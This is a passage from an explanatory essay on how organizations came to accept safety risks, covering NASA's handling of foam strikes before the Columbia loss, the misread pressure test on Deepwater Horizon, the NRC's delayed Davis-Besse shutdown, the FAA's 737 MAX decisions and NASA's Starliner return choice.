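NASA's headquarters safety office separately estimated a 99 percent chance that the ramp would not shed foam on the next flight. It included the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to shed, and left out three earlier losses from the left one. The board put the chance of shedding at about 10 percent, rather than the 1 percent implied by the office's estimate. NASA's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, questioned the case for flying, and the review changed the label from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk."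 But NASA made no change to the tank, and STS-113 launched under schedule pressure with the foam problem unresolved.

STS-113 flew at night, so nobody could see whether the ramp shed foam again. The review before Columbia's launch did not cover the STS-112 strike, because the rules required it to cover anomalies but not actions.

The schedule gave managers a reason to prefer the weaker classification. NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on February 19, 2004. The station was over budget and behind schedule, and the agency feared losing support from the White House and Congress if it missed the date. Meeting the deadline would take ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the day. If STS-113 had slipped past early December, the station's crew would have exceeded its 180-day limit in orbit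 and NASA would have missed the Node 2 date.

Senior managers denied undue pressure, but employees described a great deal of it, and the board believed the employees. The board had circumstantial evidence that the deadline affected the foam decision, and it formally found only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" managers. NASA had also grounded the whole fleet that summer over technical problems, despite the lost time. The deadline probably mattered most for problems that managers already thought minor, such as foam. By December, managers were taking risks for a deadline they expected to miss, since they put the most likely date for Node 2 between March 19 and April 19.

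### Columbia's 16 days in orbit

Columbia launched on January 16, 2003, and foam from the left bipod ramp struck its left wing about 82 seconds later. Photo analysts noticed the strike the next morning. It was larger than any they had seen, and no camera had a clear view of the damage. The contractor that ran shuttle operations classed the strike as out-of-family, and engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team. That afternoon, before the team had analyzed anything, managers recorded that they had little concern.

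Engineers made three separate requests for pictures of the wing, which military satellites or telescopes might have provided:

- On the second day of the flight, the head of the photo group asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy.
- On the sixth day, a contractor's manager asked Lambert Austin, who ran the office that coordinated the shuttle's systems.
- Also on the sixth day, Rodney Rocha, the assessment team's NASA co-chair, wrote to his engineering managers: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

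Hale and Austin asked the Defense Department for pictures, and it began preparing to take them. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team in charge of the flight, then asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures. They said no, and NASA canceled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham never asked the assessment team. Its members learned that they would need to show a "mandatory" need, but nobody told them how. They had to establish that the damage was bad before they could get the pictures they wanted for assessing it.

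According to notes the board obtained, Ham said nothing could be done even if the pictures showed damage. She also worried that turning the shuttle for the cameras would interrupt science experiments. Other managers doubted the pictures would be sharp enough, although nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's cameras could do.

Ham reread the case for flying after STS-112 and told Dittemore that the "rationale was lousy then and still is." She also asked whether foam was too light ever to endanger the orbiter, and Austin answered firmly that it was not. But she was due to help manage the next launch, and the board concluded that her main concern was whether the foam would delay it.

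### A model outside its tested range

Without pictures, the engineers relied on Crater, an equation that estimates how deeply debris will penetrate a tile:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ₁^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × ρ₂^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of penetration, and L, d and ρ₁ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is the part of the debris's speed directed straight into the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S and ρ₂ are the tile's strength and density. Engineers had calibrated the equation with test shots, so its accuracy was unknown for debris unlike the test pieces.

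Those pieces were at most 3 cubic inches. The foam that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large. Its diameter was 6 inches, three times the equation's upper limit, although its speed and density were within range. The analyst who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had doubts about applying it here.

Crater, an equation for predicting tile damage, predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick. The team assessing the strike discounted this result because the equation had overestimated damage in tests and did not account for a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. But those tests used small pieces, and nobody had checked whether the equation would also overestimate the damage from a large one.

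The team treated the wing's front edge similarly. A similar equation, calibrated with ice, predicted that debris would penetrate the edge's carbon panels if it hit at more than 15 degrees. On one possible path, the foam would have hit them at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that it would not get through because foam is lighter than ice. After the accident, investigators fired foam at such panels and caused damage ranging from cracks to a 16-by-17-inch hole, according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*.

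On January 24 the team briefed a room so full that people stood in the hallway. The team stressed the uncertainties but concluded that its analysis did not show a safety-of-flight issue. A manager then gave Ham's team a short spoken summary. When Ham asked whether the damage would be "a turnaround issue only," he said yes, and the official minutes did not mention the foam.

The board found that managers had required engineers to prove the situation unsafe, when they should have required proof that it was safe. A high evidence threshold was particularly inappropriate here, because pictures would have taken only a little time and nobody was asking to halt anything.

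Pictures of the damage might also have helped save the crew. In a study for the board, NASA estimated that workers could have prepared Atlantis for a rescue launch by February 10, five days before Columbia would have run out of the canisters that cleaned its air. The plan would have required almost flawless preparation and exposed a second crew to the same foam risk. The board considered it challenging but feasible if managers had confirmed the damage within the first week of the flight.

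### How far the two accidents match

NASA studied the Challenger disaster and changed its structure, but still repeated the pattern with Columbia. After Challenger, it moved control of the shuttle program to headquarters and created a central safety office, but did not give that office direct authority over safety staff at the space centers. In the decade before Columbia, the program lost 40 percent of its purchasing power, and NASA cut safety staff and relied more on contractors. Management later undid many of the reforms. According to the board, the many changes also encouraged people to believe the shuttle was safe.

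NASA did not apply the lesson of Challenger to foam loss. Even during the Challenger inquiry, the shuttle program manager, Arnold Aldrich, cited the agency's handling of foam loss as an example of good risk management.

The board found the same gradual acceptance of damage in the Challenger and Columbia accidents. When engineers became worried, they lacked the data to overturn the earlier approvals, because NASA had never paid for the necessary tests.

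The board also found differences between the Challenger and Columbia cases. Engineers had written increasingly alarmed memos about the O-rings, but the board found no similar series of memos about foam. The Challenger decision involved 34 people on a teleconference one evening, whereas discussion of Columbia's wing spread across several NASA centers over days. NASA invited no safety staff to the Challenger teleconference, while those who attended the Columbia meetings in 2003 challenged nothing.

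NASA moved the O-ring joint to a more serious category in 1982, although many managers still trusted its backup seal. NASA later downgraded foam to a less serious category. The board wrote that the agency had also downgraded the joint before Challenger, which made the two cases look more alike than they were.

Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching Challenger, whereas Columbia's engineers asked for more evidence, did not get it, and then agreed that the shuttle was safe to land. Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it, and four days later he reported that the last piece of analysis showed no safety issue. Columbia was already in orbit by then. The real opportunity to stop flights had come in October 2002, when adopting the photo analysts' recommendation would have required NASA to deal with the foam before flying again.

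*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, credits Vaughan with writing most of the chapter that compares the accidents, and her CV lists her as a consultant and a member of the report's editorial staff. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) writes that analogy first carried her theory from sociology into public debate and policy. The chapter applies her concepts and cites her book, so its conclusion that NASA had normalized foam loss cannot count as separate confirmation of her theory.

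Her influence probably explains the chapter's vocabulary and emphasis on similarities, but the main facts do not depend on her. Sally Ride, who served on both investigations, remarked on "echoes" of Challenger during the inquiry. NASA's records from before the accident document the no-debris rule, the successive classifications of foam, and the decision to let two more shuttles fly before anyone had explained the STS-112 strike.

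## How a failed pressure test on Deepwater Horizon was accepted

The crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon persuaded itself to accept a failed safety test in about three hours, whereas NASA took years to accept foam strikes as routine. On April 20, 2010, the rig was finishing the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico. Less than two hours after the crew declared the well sealed, oil and gas rushed up to the rig and exploded. Eleven men died, and the well caused the largest offshore oil spill in US history.

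BP was in charge of the well and designed it from Houston. It hired the rig and crew from Transocean and the cementing from Halliburton, and kept two employees on board, called well site leaders, to direct the work. The main public account is *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, a chapter of the January 2011 report by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, a presidential commission.

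### What the test measures

The oil and gas in the rock at the bottom of the Macondo well were under high pressure. During drilling, the weight of a column of heavy fluid called mud kept them out of the well. BP then lined the well with steel pipe, and Halliburton pumped in cement to seal the bottom. BP planned to send the rig to another job and have a smaller one finish the well later. Before leaving, the crew had to replace much of the mud with lighter seawater. This would cut the pressure at the bottom by about 2,350 psi and leave the new cement as the only physical barrier until the crew set another plug higher up.

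A negative-pressure test creates the same conditions in a controlled way. The crew lowers the pressure inside the well and checks whether anything leaks in, much as someone might suck air out of a jar to find out whether the lid lets it back in. At Macondo the test had four steps:

1. Pump seawater down the drill pipe, a long tube that hung inside the well, to push the mud above it up toward the rig.
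2. Close a rubber ring around the drill pipe at the seafloor, so that the mud above the ring no longer presses on the well.
3. Open the drill pipe on the rig and let fluid out until the pressure falls to zero.
4. Close the pipe and watch the gauge.

The well passes a negative-pressure test if the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows out when the pipe is open. If the pressure rises, something is entering the well. The crew had already tested the well at high pressure that day and found no leaks, but only the negative-pressure test could check the cement at the bottom.

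### The evening of April 20

When the crew first opened the drill pipe, at about 5 p.m., the pressure did not fall below 266 psi. When they closed it, the pressure rose to 1,262 psi. They then noticed fluid leaking down past the rubber ring and tightened the ring. The leak could have explained the readings up to that point.

On the second attempt the pressure did reach zero, but about 15 barrels of fluid came out. A simple calculation would have predicted three to five barrels, but nobody had done it. With the pipe closed, the pressure rose to at least 773 psi. On the third attempt it rose from zero to 1,400 psi, roughly what the gauge would have shown if the well had contained no cement.

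The well site leaders, Bob Kaluza and Don Vidrine, discussed this reading with the Transocean crew. By their account, Jason Anderson, a Transocean supervisor, attributed it to a "bladder effect," in which the heavy mud above the rubber ring pushed down on it and the ring passed the pressure into the well. He reportedly told them "this happens all the time." Every expert the investigators consulted said no such effect exists. Even if it did, opening the pipe would have released the pressure.

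Anderson and the driller, Dewey Revette, who apparently agreed with him, both died in the explosion. Kaluza and Vidrine declined to speak to the investigators, so the account rests on notes from BP's own interviews and a BP trainee's testimony, and Transocean has challenged it. But Kaluza defended the bladder effect in writing within a week of the blowout, according to Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*, so at least one of the BP men seems to have believed in it.

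Vidrine insisted on a second test using the kill line, a narrower pipe that ran from the rig to the well. BP had named this line in its permit application. Less than a barrel of water came out, and then nothing flowed for 30 minutes. However, the pressure in the drill pipe was still 1,400 psi. Both pipes were connected to the same well, so they should have shown the same pressure.

Something had probably blocked the kill line. BP had separated the mud from the seawater with 454 barrels of thick fluid, more than twice the usual amount. The fluid was left over from plugging cracks in the rock, and nobody at BP or on the rig had used this mixture as a separator before. Sending it down the well allowed BP to dump it at sea instead of shipping it ashore as hazardous waste. Some of it had leaked below the rubber ring and may have clogged the line. A valve left closed by mistake would also have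 produced a reading of zero.

At 8 p.m. the well site leaders and crew declared the test a success, and two minutes later the crew began removing the remaining mud. Shortly before 9 p.m. Vidrine told a BP engineer in Houston, who had the well's data on his screen, that there had been problems with the test but they had resolved them. At about 9:30 Revette noticed a pressure difference between the two pipes again, and a colleague saw him and Anderson discussing it calmly. Mud was spilling onto the rig floor by 9:43, and the first explosion followed at about 9:49.

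### What a delay would have cost

BP paid about $533,000 a day for the rig. It had spent more than $142 million on a well it had originally expected to cost $96 million, and the work was at least 38 days behind schedule. Repairing the cement could have taken many more days. Four months earlier, gas had broken through a barrier on another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, after a similar test. That crew closed the well in time, but Transocean still lost 11.2 days of work and more than £5 million.

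At 8 p.m., however, nobody yet had to choose between continuing and starting a long repair. The crew could have flushed out the thick fluid and repeated the test within hours. Calling Houston for advice would have cost almost nothing, and the men had called the day before about a different problem. The rig's cost therefore does not fully explain why they stopped investigating, although further investigation might have shown that the well needed an expensive repair.

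The National Commission listed nine decisions that increased the risk at Macondo. Seven saved time, and for the other two the effect on time was unclear. The time-saving decisions included these:

- BP used six centralizers, which hold the steel lining in the middle of the hole so that cement flows evenly around it. Halliburton's computer model called for more, and BP flew 15 extra ones to the rig. John Guide, who led BP's wells team, objected that they might come loose and would take ten hours to install.
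- Halliburton pumped the cement apparently before it had the result of its final stability test. Three earlier tests had indicated that the mixture was unstable.
- BP sent home technicians who were waiting to check the cement with sound waves. Halliburton later said that this check would have detected the likely fault; BP thought it unlikely.
- BP did not install another barrier before removing the mud.

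The National Commission wrote that many of the decisions clearly saved the companies significant time and money, "whether purposeful or not." It added in a footnote that it could not say whether anyone had consciously chosen a riskier option because it was cheaper. Its main complaint was that BP had no formal way of checking whether the cheaper option was equally safe.

The commission's staff investigators went a little further and thought it reasonable to infer that the overruns had affected decisions, consciously or not. Almost every witness denied feeling unusual pressure, but BP's list of risks for the well covered effects on cost and schedule and left out safety. In its staff evaluations, BP rewarded fast drilling and measured safety largely by counting injuries, which would not have shown that a blowout was becoming more likely.

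BP also seems to have been willing to give up part of the well to avoid a hazard it recognized, which is evidence against greed as the whole explanation. On April 9 the mud cracked the rock near the bottom of the well, and BP stopped drilling 1,840 feet short of its target because it considered going deeper unsafe. Its engineers then used less cement than usual and pumped it slowly, mainly because they feared cracking the rock again, although these choices made a good seal less likely.

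### Slow drift or a single misreading

The pressure test did not follow the kind of series of official decisions that marks normalization of deviance. Nobody had approved a reading of 200 psi on one well and 800 psi on the next, so Kaluza and Vidrine had no accepted figure that could make 1,400 psi look normal. When the readings grew during the evening, the men looked for another explanation rather than raising a limit.

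The best evidence of drift in the test itself is Anderson's reported remark that the pressure returned like this all the time. If crews had often seen this and carried on without trouble, they could have learned to ignore it, as people do with near misses. But nobody has documented those earlier cases, and even if they occurred, they would show an informal habit among drillers, not a standard that an organization relaxed.

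Missing rules and poor training explain more of the decision to accept the test. Federal regulations did not require a negative-pressure test, and neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for running or interpreting one. The instructions for Macondo gave no expected pressures and no plan for a failed test. Both well site leaders later described a pass by whether fluid flowed. That criterion ignores pressure, and the kill line met it. BP had also recently reorganized its drilling staff, and Bartlit Beck quotes a message from that period that contains a complaint about "chaos" and the question "What is my authority?"

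Ignorance of the test cannot fully explain why the men accepted the result, though. They recognized that 1,400 psi was worrying and discussed it for so long that, by Vidrine's account, the crew found his persistence funny. They needed the bladder effect to explain the pressure only because they knew it was supposed to stay at zero.

This part of the evening looks most like confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support an existing belief. The National Commission concluded that the men had assumed the well could not be flowing, and kept running tests and looking for explanations until they had convinced themselves it was not. The way they weighed the two pressure readings supports this. A blocked kill line reads zero whether or not the well leaks, so the zero reading there was weak evidence of a good seal. The 1,400 psi in the drill pipe was stronger evidence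 of a leak, because a sealed well could hardly have produced it, but the men gave more weight to the kill line.

In a negative-pressure test, the crew should assume the well is not sealed until the test shows that it is, and any unexplained pressure is a reason to stop. Accepting the untested bladder effect theory reversed this burden of proof, because anyone with doubts now had to refute the theory. The trainee asked about the bladder effect that evening and accepted Anderson's answer, but agreed after the blowout that it made no sense. A National Academies committee traced the accident to the decision to proceed despite repeated signs that the cement had failed. The US Chemical Safety Board's investigation, CSB (2016), uses the mismatched readings as a case study in non-technical skills such as communication and decision-making.

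### Hopkins's explanation

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins places the decisive error earlier in the day. In *Decisões desastrosas* (2022), the Portuguese edition of *Disastrous Decisions*, he asks why the engineers called the cement job a success when it had failed. According to a review by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, he argues that this announcement biased the tests and decisions that followed. *Safety barriers* (2014), a journal article based on his analysis, puts the announcement at 5:45 a.m., 16 hours before the blowout.

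That morning, BP judged the cement job a success mainly because no fluid had escaped into the cracked rock. From that, the engineers could learn little about where the cement had settled or whether it had sealed the well. By evening, the men on the rig assumed that the well was sealed and that the pressure test only had to confirm it.

Hopkins's argument matters because oil companies rely on several defenses in case one fails. Suppose that the cement fails one time in ten, the crew misreads a bad test one time in ten, and the people monitoring the well miss a leak one time in ten. If these failures are independent, all three will happen in about one well in a thousand. But if confidence in the cement makes people explain away the test, and confidence in the test makes them less watchful, the chance of all three failing could approach one in ten.

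The National Commission gave several reasons why the men misread the test, so the SPE review is somewhat unfair to it in contrasting Hopkins with investigations that stop once they have identified the errors. The commission stressed that BP had not told the men on the rig how difficult the cement job had been, and thought they might have been readier to believe the well was flowing if they had known. According to Hopkins, they had also received a positive message that made them less likely to believe it. His account better explains why BP's shore team, which knew about the difficulties, was confident too.

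### Where drift is more plausible

Some of the decisions around the test look more like gradual drift. BP changed its plan for leaving the well at least four times in nine days without a formal risk assessment. One of its well site leaders said it was not unusual to receive such changes by email with no assessment. But BP's rules required formal review only for changes to the well's design, so the lack of assessment was mainly a gap in the rules that people had become used to.

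The federal regulator's conduct comes closer to Vaughan's definition, because officials repeatedly approved departures from written rules. The rules normally required the upper cement plug to be within 1,000 feet of the seafloor. BP asked to put it 3,300 feet down, and an official approved the request in less than 90 minutes. Staff also said they routinely granted deepwater wells certain other exemptions, mostly from rules on testing the blowout preventer, the stack of emergency valves at the seafloor. Officials may also have approved these departures because the rules suited shallow wells better than deep ones. Choosing between this explanation and normalization of deviance would require knowing how carefully officials checked that each exemption was safe.

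The North Sea incident is a clearer case of structural secrecy. Transocean prepared a presentation warning that "tested barriers can fail" and sent a milder advisory to part of its fleet on April 14, six days before the Macondo blowout. According to the company, neither reached the Deepwater Horizon crew.

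## Stopping late and stopping in time at Davis-Besse, Boeing and NASA

On Deepwater Horizon, the men who judged the pressure test were also trying to finish the well. Regulators don't have that conflict of interest, but they can also hesitate to stop an operation on incomplete evidence. In November 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio over suspected cracks, but then let it run for six more weeks. When workers inspected the reactor, they found that acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole almost through its steel lid.

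### Suspected cracks at Davis-Besse

The lid, called the reactor vessel head, was 6 inches of carbon steel with a thin stainless steel lining. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, passed through it, most of them for the rods that control the nuclear reaction. The water inside the reactor contained boric acid, which helps control the reaction but corrodes carbon steel. A crack along the length of a nozzle would normally leak long before it caused an accident. A crack around the nozzle was more dangerous because it could cut the nozzle loose. The pressure would then shoot the nozzle out of the head, and cooling water would escape through the hole.

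In early 2001 workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks around nozzles in two of its reactors. That August the NRC asked the owners of all 69 US reactors of this general type about their nozzles. It suggested that the owners of the 12 reactors most at risk shut them down and inspect the nozzles by December 31, or explain why they could safely wait. By mid-November only Davis-Besse had no agreed plan. Its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown at the end of March.

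The NRC had strong indirect evidence of cracks at Davis-Besse. The plant was one of seven operating reactors that Babcock & Wilcox had built to this design, and the other six all had cracked nozzles, including three with cracks running around the nozzle. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, gives a seven in eight chance that Davis-Besse had cracked nozzles too. FirstEnergy itself estimated that between one and nine nozzles were leaking. It also sent photographs from earlier inspections, but the NRC's staff found them too poor to be useful.

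*NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (NRC Inspector General, 2002) reports that on November 16 the director of the NRC's reactor office forwarded a draft shutdown order, with a memo calling it "unacceptable" to run the plant past December 31 without an inspection. The agency's lawyers had no objection. But around November 27, at the director's request, a senior manager called FirstEnergy's president and asked whether the company could offer anything that would make the order unnecessary.

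FirstEnergy offered to shut down by February 16, lower the reactor's temperature from 605 to 598°F, and assign an operator to respond to an accident. One NRC official later described the measures as "window dressing," since so small a drop in temperature would hardly slow a crack over seven weeks. After accepting the offer, the NRC learned that the operator would have other duties.

About a dozen NRC managers and specialists met on November 28 and voted twice by a show of hands. Three people voted to issue the order rather than accept the offer. In the other vote, everyone thought a nozzle was unlikely to break loose before February 16. The director accepted the offer the next day.

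One of the three dissenters, the risk analyst Steven Long, later wrote to the commissioners. In *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* (2003), he wrote that managers outnumbered technical reviewers at the meeting and that in the first vote, managers opposed the order and reviewers supported it. He agreed that a nozzle was unlikely to be ejected but denied that this ruled out a significant safety concern. NRC regulations required an "extremely low" probability that this part of the reactor would leak or burst, which is a much stricter test than "unlikely."

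### The proof the NRC wanted

Davis-Besse's license prohibited any leak through the reactor vessel or its nozzles, and a confirmed leak would have forced the plant to shut down within 30 hours. NRC staff had not confirmed a leak, but federal rules also allowed the agency to act if it lacked "reasonable assurance" that a plant was safe. The Inspector General found that many staff members were unwilling to act without "absolute proof" of a violation, and concluded that the NRC had informally set an unreasonably high burden of proof.

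The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, agreed in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). It called the demand for proof a Catch-22, because the NRC could get proof only by inspecting the nozzles, which required shutting down the plant. Columbia's engineers had faced the same Catch-22 when they requested pictures of the wing.

The NRC's commissioners rejected the finding. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, their chairman, Meserve (2003), wrote that the staff needed a confirmed leak only if they based the order on a license violation, and that they had planned to base it on the lack of assurance. He had no doubt that they would have issued it if FirstEnergy had not justified the delay. The draft order supports him on the legal basis. However, the director told the Inspector General that he had lacked grounds to issue it, and a colleague described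 the agency's reluctance to act in "gray" cases that it might have to defend in court. That fear was unfounded here, because FirstEnergy's president had already told the director that the company would shut down voluntarily if the NRC's staff remained unconvinced.

The deadline also helped shift the burden of proof. In August the NRC had asked owners to show why they could wait. By late November the commissioners' assistants were asking the staff why the plant would be less safe on January 5 than on December 31. Nobody could answer, because the staff had picked the date for convenience. It fell at the end of the year and gave the plants time to share scarce inspectors and equipment. Any deadline for a slowly growing danger has this weakness, so the same question would have been just as hard to answer on February 16.

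NRC staff also calculated the risk of waiting. They put the chance that a nozzle would break loose at 1 in 50 per year, and the chance that the resulting leak would damage the reactor core at 1 in 370:

1/50 × 1/370 = 1/18,500 per year

The NRC estimated that running the plant for the seven extra weeks added a core damage risk of about 1 in 200,000. GAO objected that the agency's guidance would not normally permit a change that added more than 1 in 100,000 per year. NRC (2004) replied that nobody had proposed running the plant for a year, so the yearly figure was only an intermediate step. That is reasonable for a short delay, but GAO noted that separate NRC guidance on relaxing a plant's operating limits suggested a ceiling of 1 in 2 million, a tenth of the NRC's estimate.

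Long's more basic objection was that the danger had begun before January 1. At the same yearly rate, the 150 days between the NRC's August request and December 31 had already added a risk of about 1 in 45,000, more than the guidance allowed for a whole year. The method therefore could not justify waiting until December, let alone February.

Long also distrusted the model because American specialists had discovered only that year that cracks could form around these nozzles. FirstEnergy's calculation left out the four nozzles at the center of the head, which it assumed could not crack in this way. Three of those four turned out to be leaking. Long thought the agency was using an unreliable model to make an inspection seem less urgent, when the inspection would have supplied the data the model lacked.

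### How much the owner's costs counted

FirstEnergy told the NRC that an extra shutdown would be expensive, might reduce the winter electricity supply in northwestern Ohio, and would expose inspectors to more radiation. The Inspector General concluded that a desire to reduce the company's losses had driven the delay "in large part." He pointed out that one of the NRC's official goals was to reduce "unnecessary regulatory burden." The director told him it was right to consider an owner's business case as long as safety came first. One manager had written in an email that an immediate shutdown would be "punitive" if the plant then sat idle for a month waiting for inspection equipment.

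Meserve replied that the NRC considered costs only once it was satisfied about safety, and cited the unanimous second vote. GAO could not settle the matter from the agency's records, partly because the staff kept no minutes of the meeting and did not write down their reasons until a year later.

Cost influenced the timing, since the NRC chose December 31 partly to spare owners undue expense. There is no good evidence that anyone knowingly accepted serious danger to save FirstEnergy money. But the November 27 telephone call suggests that senior officials were looking for a reason to withdraw the order, and they then accepted measures whose benefit they had not calculated.

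### The hole nobody was looking for

In February 2002 inspectors found 24 cracks in five nozzles. Only one crack ran around a nozzle, and it did not go all the way through the wall. During repairs in March, workers discovered the hole. It was about 5 inches long and 6 inches deep, and only the stainless steel lining, three-eighths of an inch thick, held back the water. The lining's designers had not meant it to withstand the pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

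Leaking boric acid had probably been corroding the vessel head for years, and this history fits normalization of deviance better than the NRC's quick negotiation does. The license permitted small leaks from valves and flanges, so workers and the NRC's on-site inspectors came to regard white acid deposits as routine. FirstEnergy repeatedly cleaned up the deposits without finding their source. The NRC had concluded in 1994 that leaking coolant could corrode a vessel head, but expected the damage to take at least six to nine years to become dangerous and did not treat it as urgent. It also rated FirstEnergy a "good performer," which meant fewer inspections.

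FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC. According to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million*, the company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to keep the plant running past December 31. The NRC's threshold might have looked less unreasonable if the information it received had been true. The NRC's own review concluded that accurate information might have revealed the damage a few months sooner.

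The plant stayed closed for two years, and FirstEnergy spent $600 million on repairs and replacement power, according to The Vindicator's *Nuke plant owners agree to $28M fine*. FirstEnergy would have spent most of that even without the six-week delay, since an inspection in December would have found much the same hole. The NRC at first rejected GAO's advice to write specific guidance on when to shut down a plant. It later told GAO that further guidance would be useful, and in 2005 it issued a procedure for urgent problems that its existing rules did not cover.

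### The 737 MAX between two crashes

Lion Air Flight 610, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered the flight-control software MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. On November 7, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to tell pilots how to recognize and counter the fault. Boeing began to rewrite the software.

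The FAA then estimated the danger with TARAM, its standard method for airliners, and finished the analysis on December 3, according to FlightGlobal. It expected 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years if nobody corrected the fault, in a fleet that would grow to 4,800 aircraft, but it let the MAX keep flying.

Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House Transportation Committee, later asked why the FAA had not grounded the aircraft at that point. He said he knew of no other certified airliner with such a crash estimate (Marco Eagle, *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes*, 2019). He also pressed the FAA's new head, Stephen Dickson, to investigate (Polek, *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*, 2019).

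Converting the lifetime total into a near-term risk makes the decision easier to understand. Spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 45 years, 15.4 accidents amount to one for every 14,000 years of flying by a single aircraft. Airlines had fewer than 400 MAX aircraft at the time, so the chance of another crash within a year would have been under 3 percent, even without counting the new instructions to pilots. This rough estimate is somewhat low because few airliners fly for 45 years. It shows how officials could expect 15 crashes and still think they had time for a repair, but it does not settle whether even a 3 percent chance of losing a full airliner was acceptable.

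The estimate was probably far too low. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, argued that the FAA had understated the risk by a factor of at least 24, according to Grams Luftfartsblogg (2019). He also asked why the agency would predict 15 disasters if it believed that warning the pilots was enough. The FAA replied that it had followed its standard procedure. One possible answer is that the prediction assumed no remedy, while the decision to keep flying relied on the warning to pilots as a temporary remedy. In that case, the FAA's safety argument depended on crews coping with the fault in an emergency, and the estimate provided no evidence that they could.

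On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after takeoff, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day, citing the similarity between two crashes of new MAX aircraft shortly after takeoff. Britain and the European Union followed on March 12. That day the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said that the agency's review showed no systemic performance problem and no basis for a grounding, and that other regulators had sent no data to justify one.

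The FAA wanted evidence that the two crashes had the same cause. According to an FAA statement in Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*, the agency completed a second risk analysis on March 12, while investigators worked overnight on satellite data that might link the flights. On March 13 the refined data showed that the Ethiopian aircraft had climbed and dived much as the Lion Air one had, and investigators had found further evidence at the crash site. Canada grounded the MAX that morning. The United States did so that afternoon and kept it grounded for 20 months.

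China's regulator asked whether the aircraft could still be shown to be safe, while the FAA asked whether anyone had shown a fault. Even without satellite data, the FAA had reason to doubt its earlier judgment. Under its own December estimate, the chance of another MCAS crash within those four and a half months was roughly 1 percent. A second crash so soon meant that either the same small fleet had suffered an unrelated disaster or the estimate was badly wrong. With Barnett's minimum correction, the chance of another MCAS crash in that period would have been above 20 percent.

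Waiting for data has an advantage, because a regulator that grounds an aircraft after every unexplained crash will often ground a safe one. But the FAA could have reversed a temporary grounding as soon as the data suggested the aircraft wasn't at fault. No MAX crashed during the three days, but the four months before them were deadlier. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* cites industry estimates that by March 2019 the aircraft had suffered about two catastrophic accidents per million flights.

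### Starliner's empty return

Starliner is a capsule that Boeing built to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Its first crewed flight, in June 2024, was supposed to last 8 to 14 days. As the capsule approached the station, several thrusters failed, and it temporarily lost some of its ability to maneuver. It also leaked helium, the gas that pushes propellant to the thrusters.

Boeing argued that its Starliner capsule could safely bring its crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, home. NASA studied the flight data, tested thrusters on the ground in New Mexico, and decided in August to bring the capsule back empty. Its managers said they could not predict well enough how the thrusters would behave during the return. Nobody had shown that the thrusters would fail, but this time the burden of proof fell on those who wanted to fly the crew home in Starliner. NASA's head, Bill Nelson,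 said that the loss of Challenger and Columbia had influenced the decision.

NASA also had an alternative that the NRC and the FAA lacked. SpaceX, its other supplier of crewed flights, could bring the two astronauts home if NASA left two seats empty on the next launch. This disrupted the station's schedule and embarrassed Boeing, but it did not cut off anyone's electricity or cancel thousands of airline flights. The case therefore does not show that NASA would have been as cautious if stopping had been much more disruptive.

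Starliner landed safely in September, and Wilmore and Williams returned in March 2025, nine months after they had left. With hindsight, they could have come home in the capsule, but its safe landing does not make NASA's decision wrong. Suppose an observer thought it equally likely that the return carried a 1 in 20 chance of disaster, which NASA would surely have refused, or a 1 in 270 chance, which it might have accepted. A capsule with the higher risk would still land safely 95 percent of the time, so after one safe landing the observer should lower the probability of the higher risk only from 50 to about 49 percent.

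A crash would have been much more informative, raising that probability to about 93 percent. But it would not have proved that NASA reasoned well, since an agency can make the right choice for bad reasons. The decision is best judged by what NASA knew in August 2024. Thrusters had already failed, NASA could not fully explain why, and the crew had another way home, so the decision looks sound.

NASA's later investigation was much less favorable to the rest of the mission. An independent team finished its report in November 2025, and NASA published it in February 2026. The team found hardware failures, gaps in the capsule's qualification testing, leadership mistakes and a breakdown in organizational culture, according to ARY News' *Boeing Starliner test flight labeled top-level mishap by NASA* (2026). Together, these problems created risks that did not meet NASA's standards for human spaceflight.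 Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) notes that the team blamed NASA's own leadership and culture as well as the hardware.

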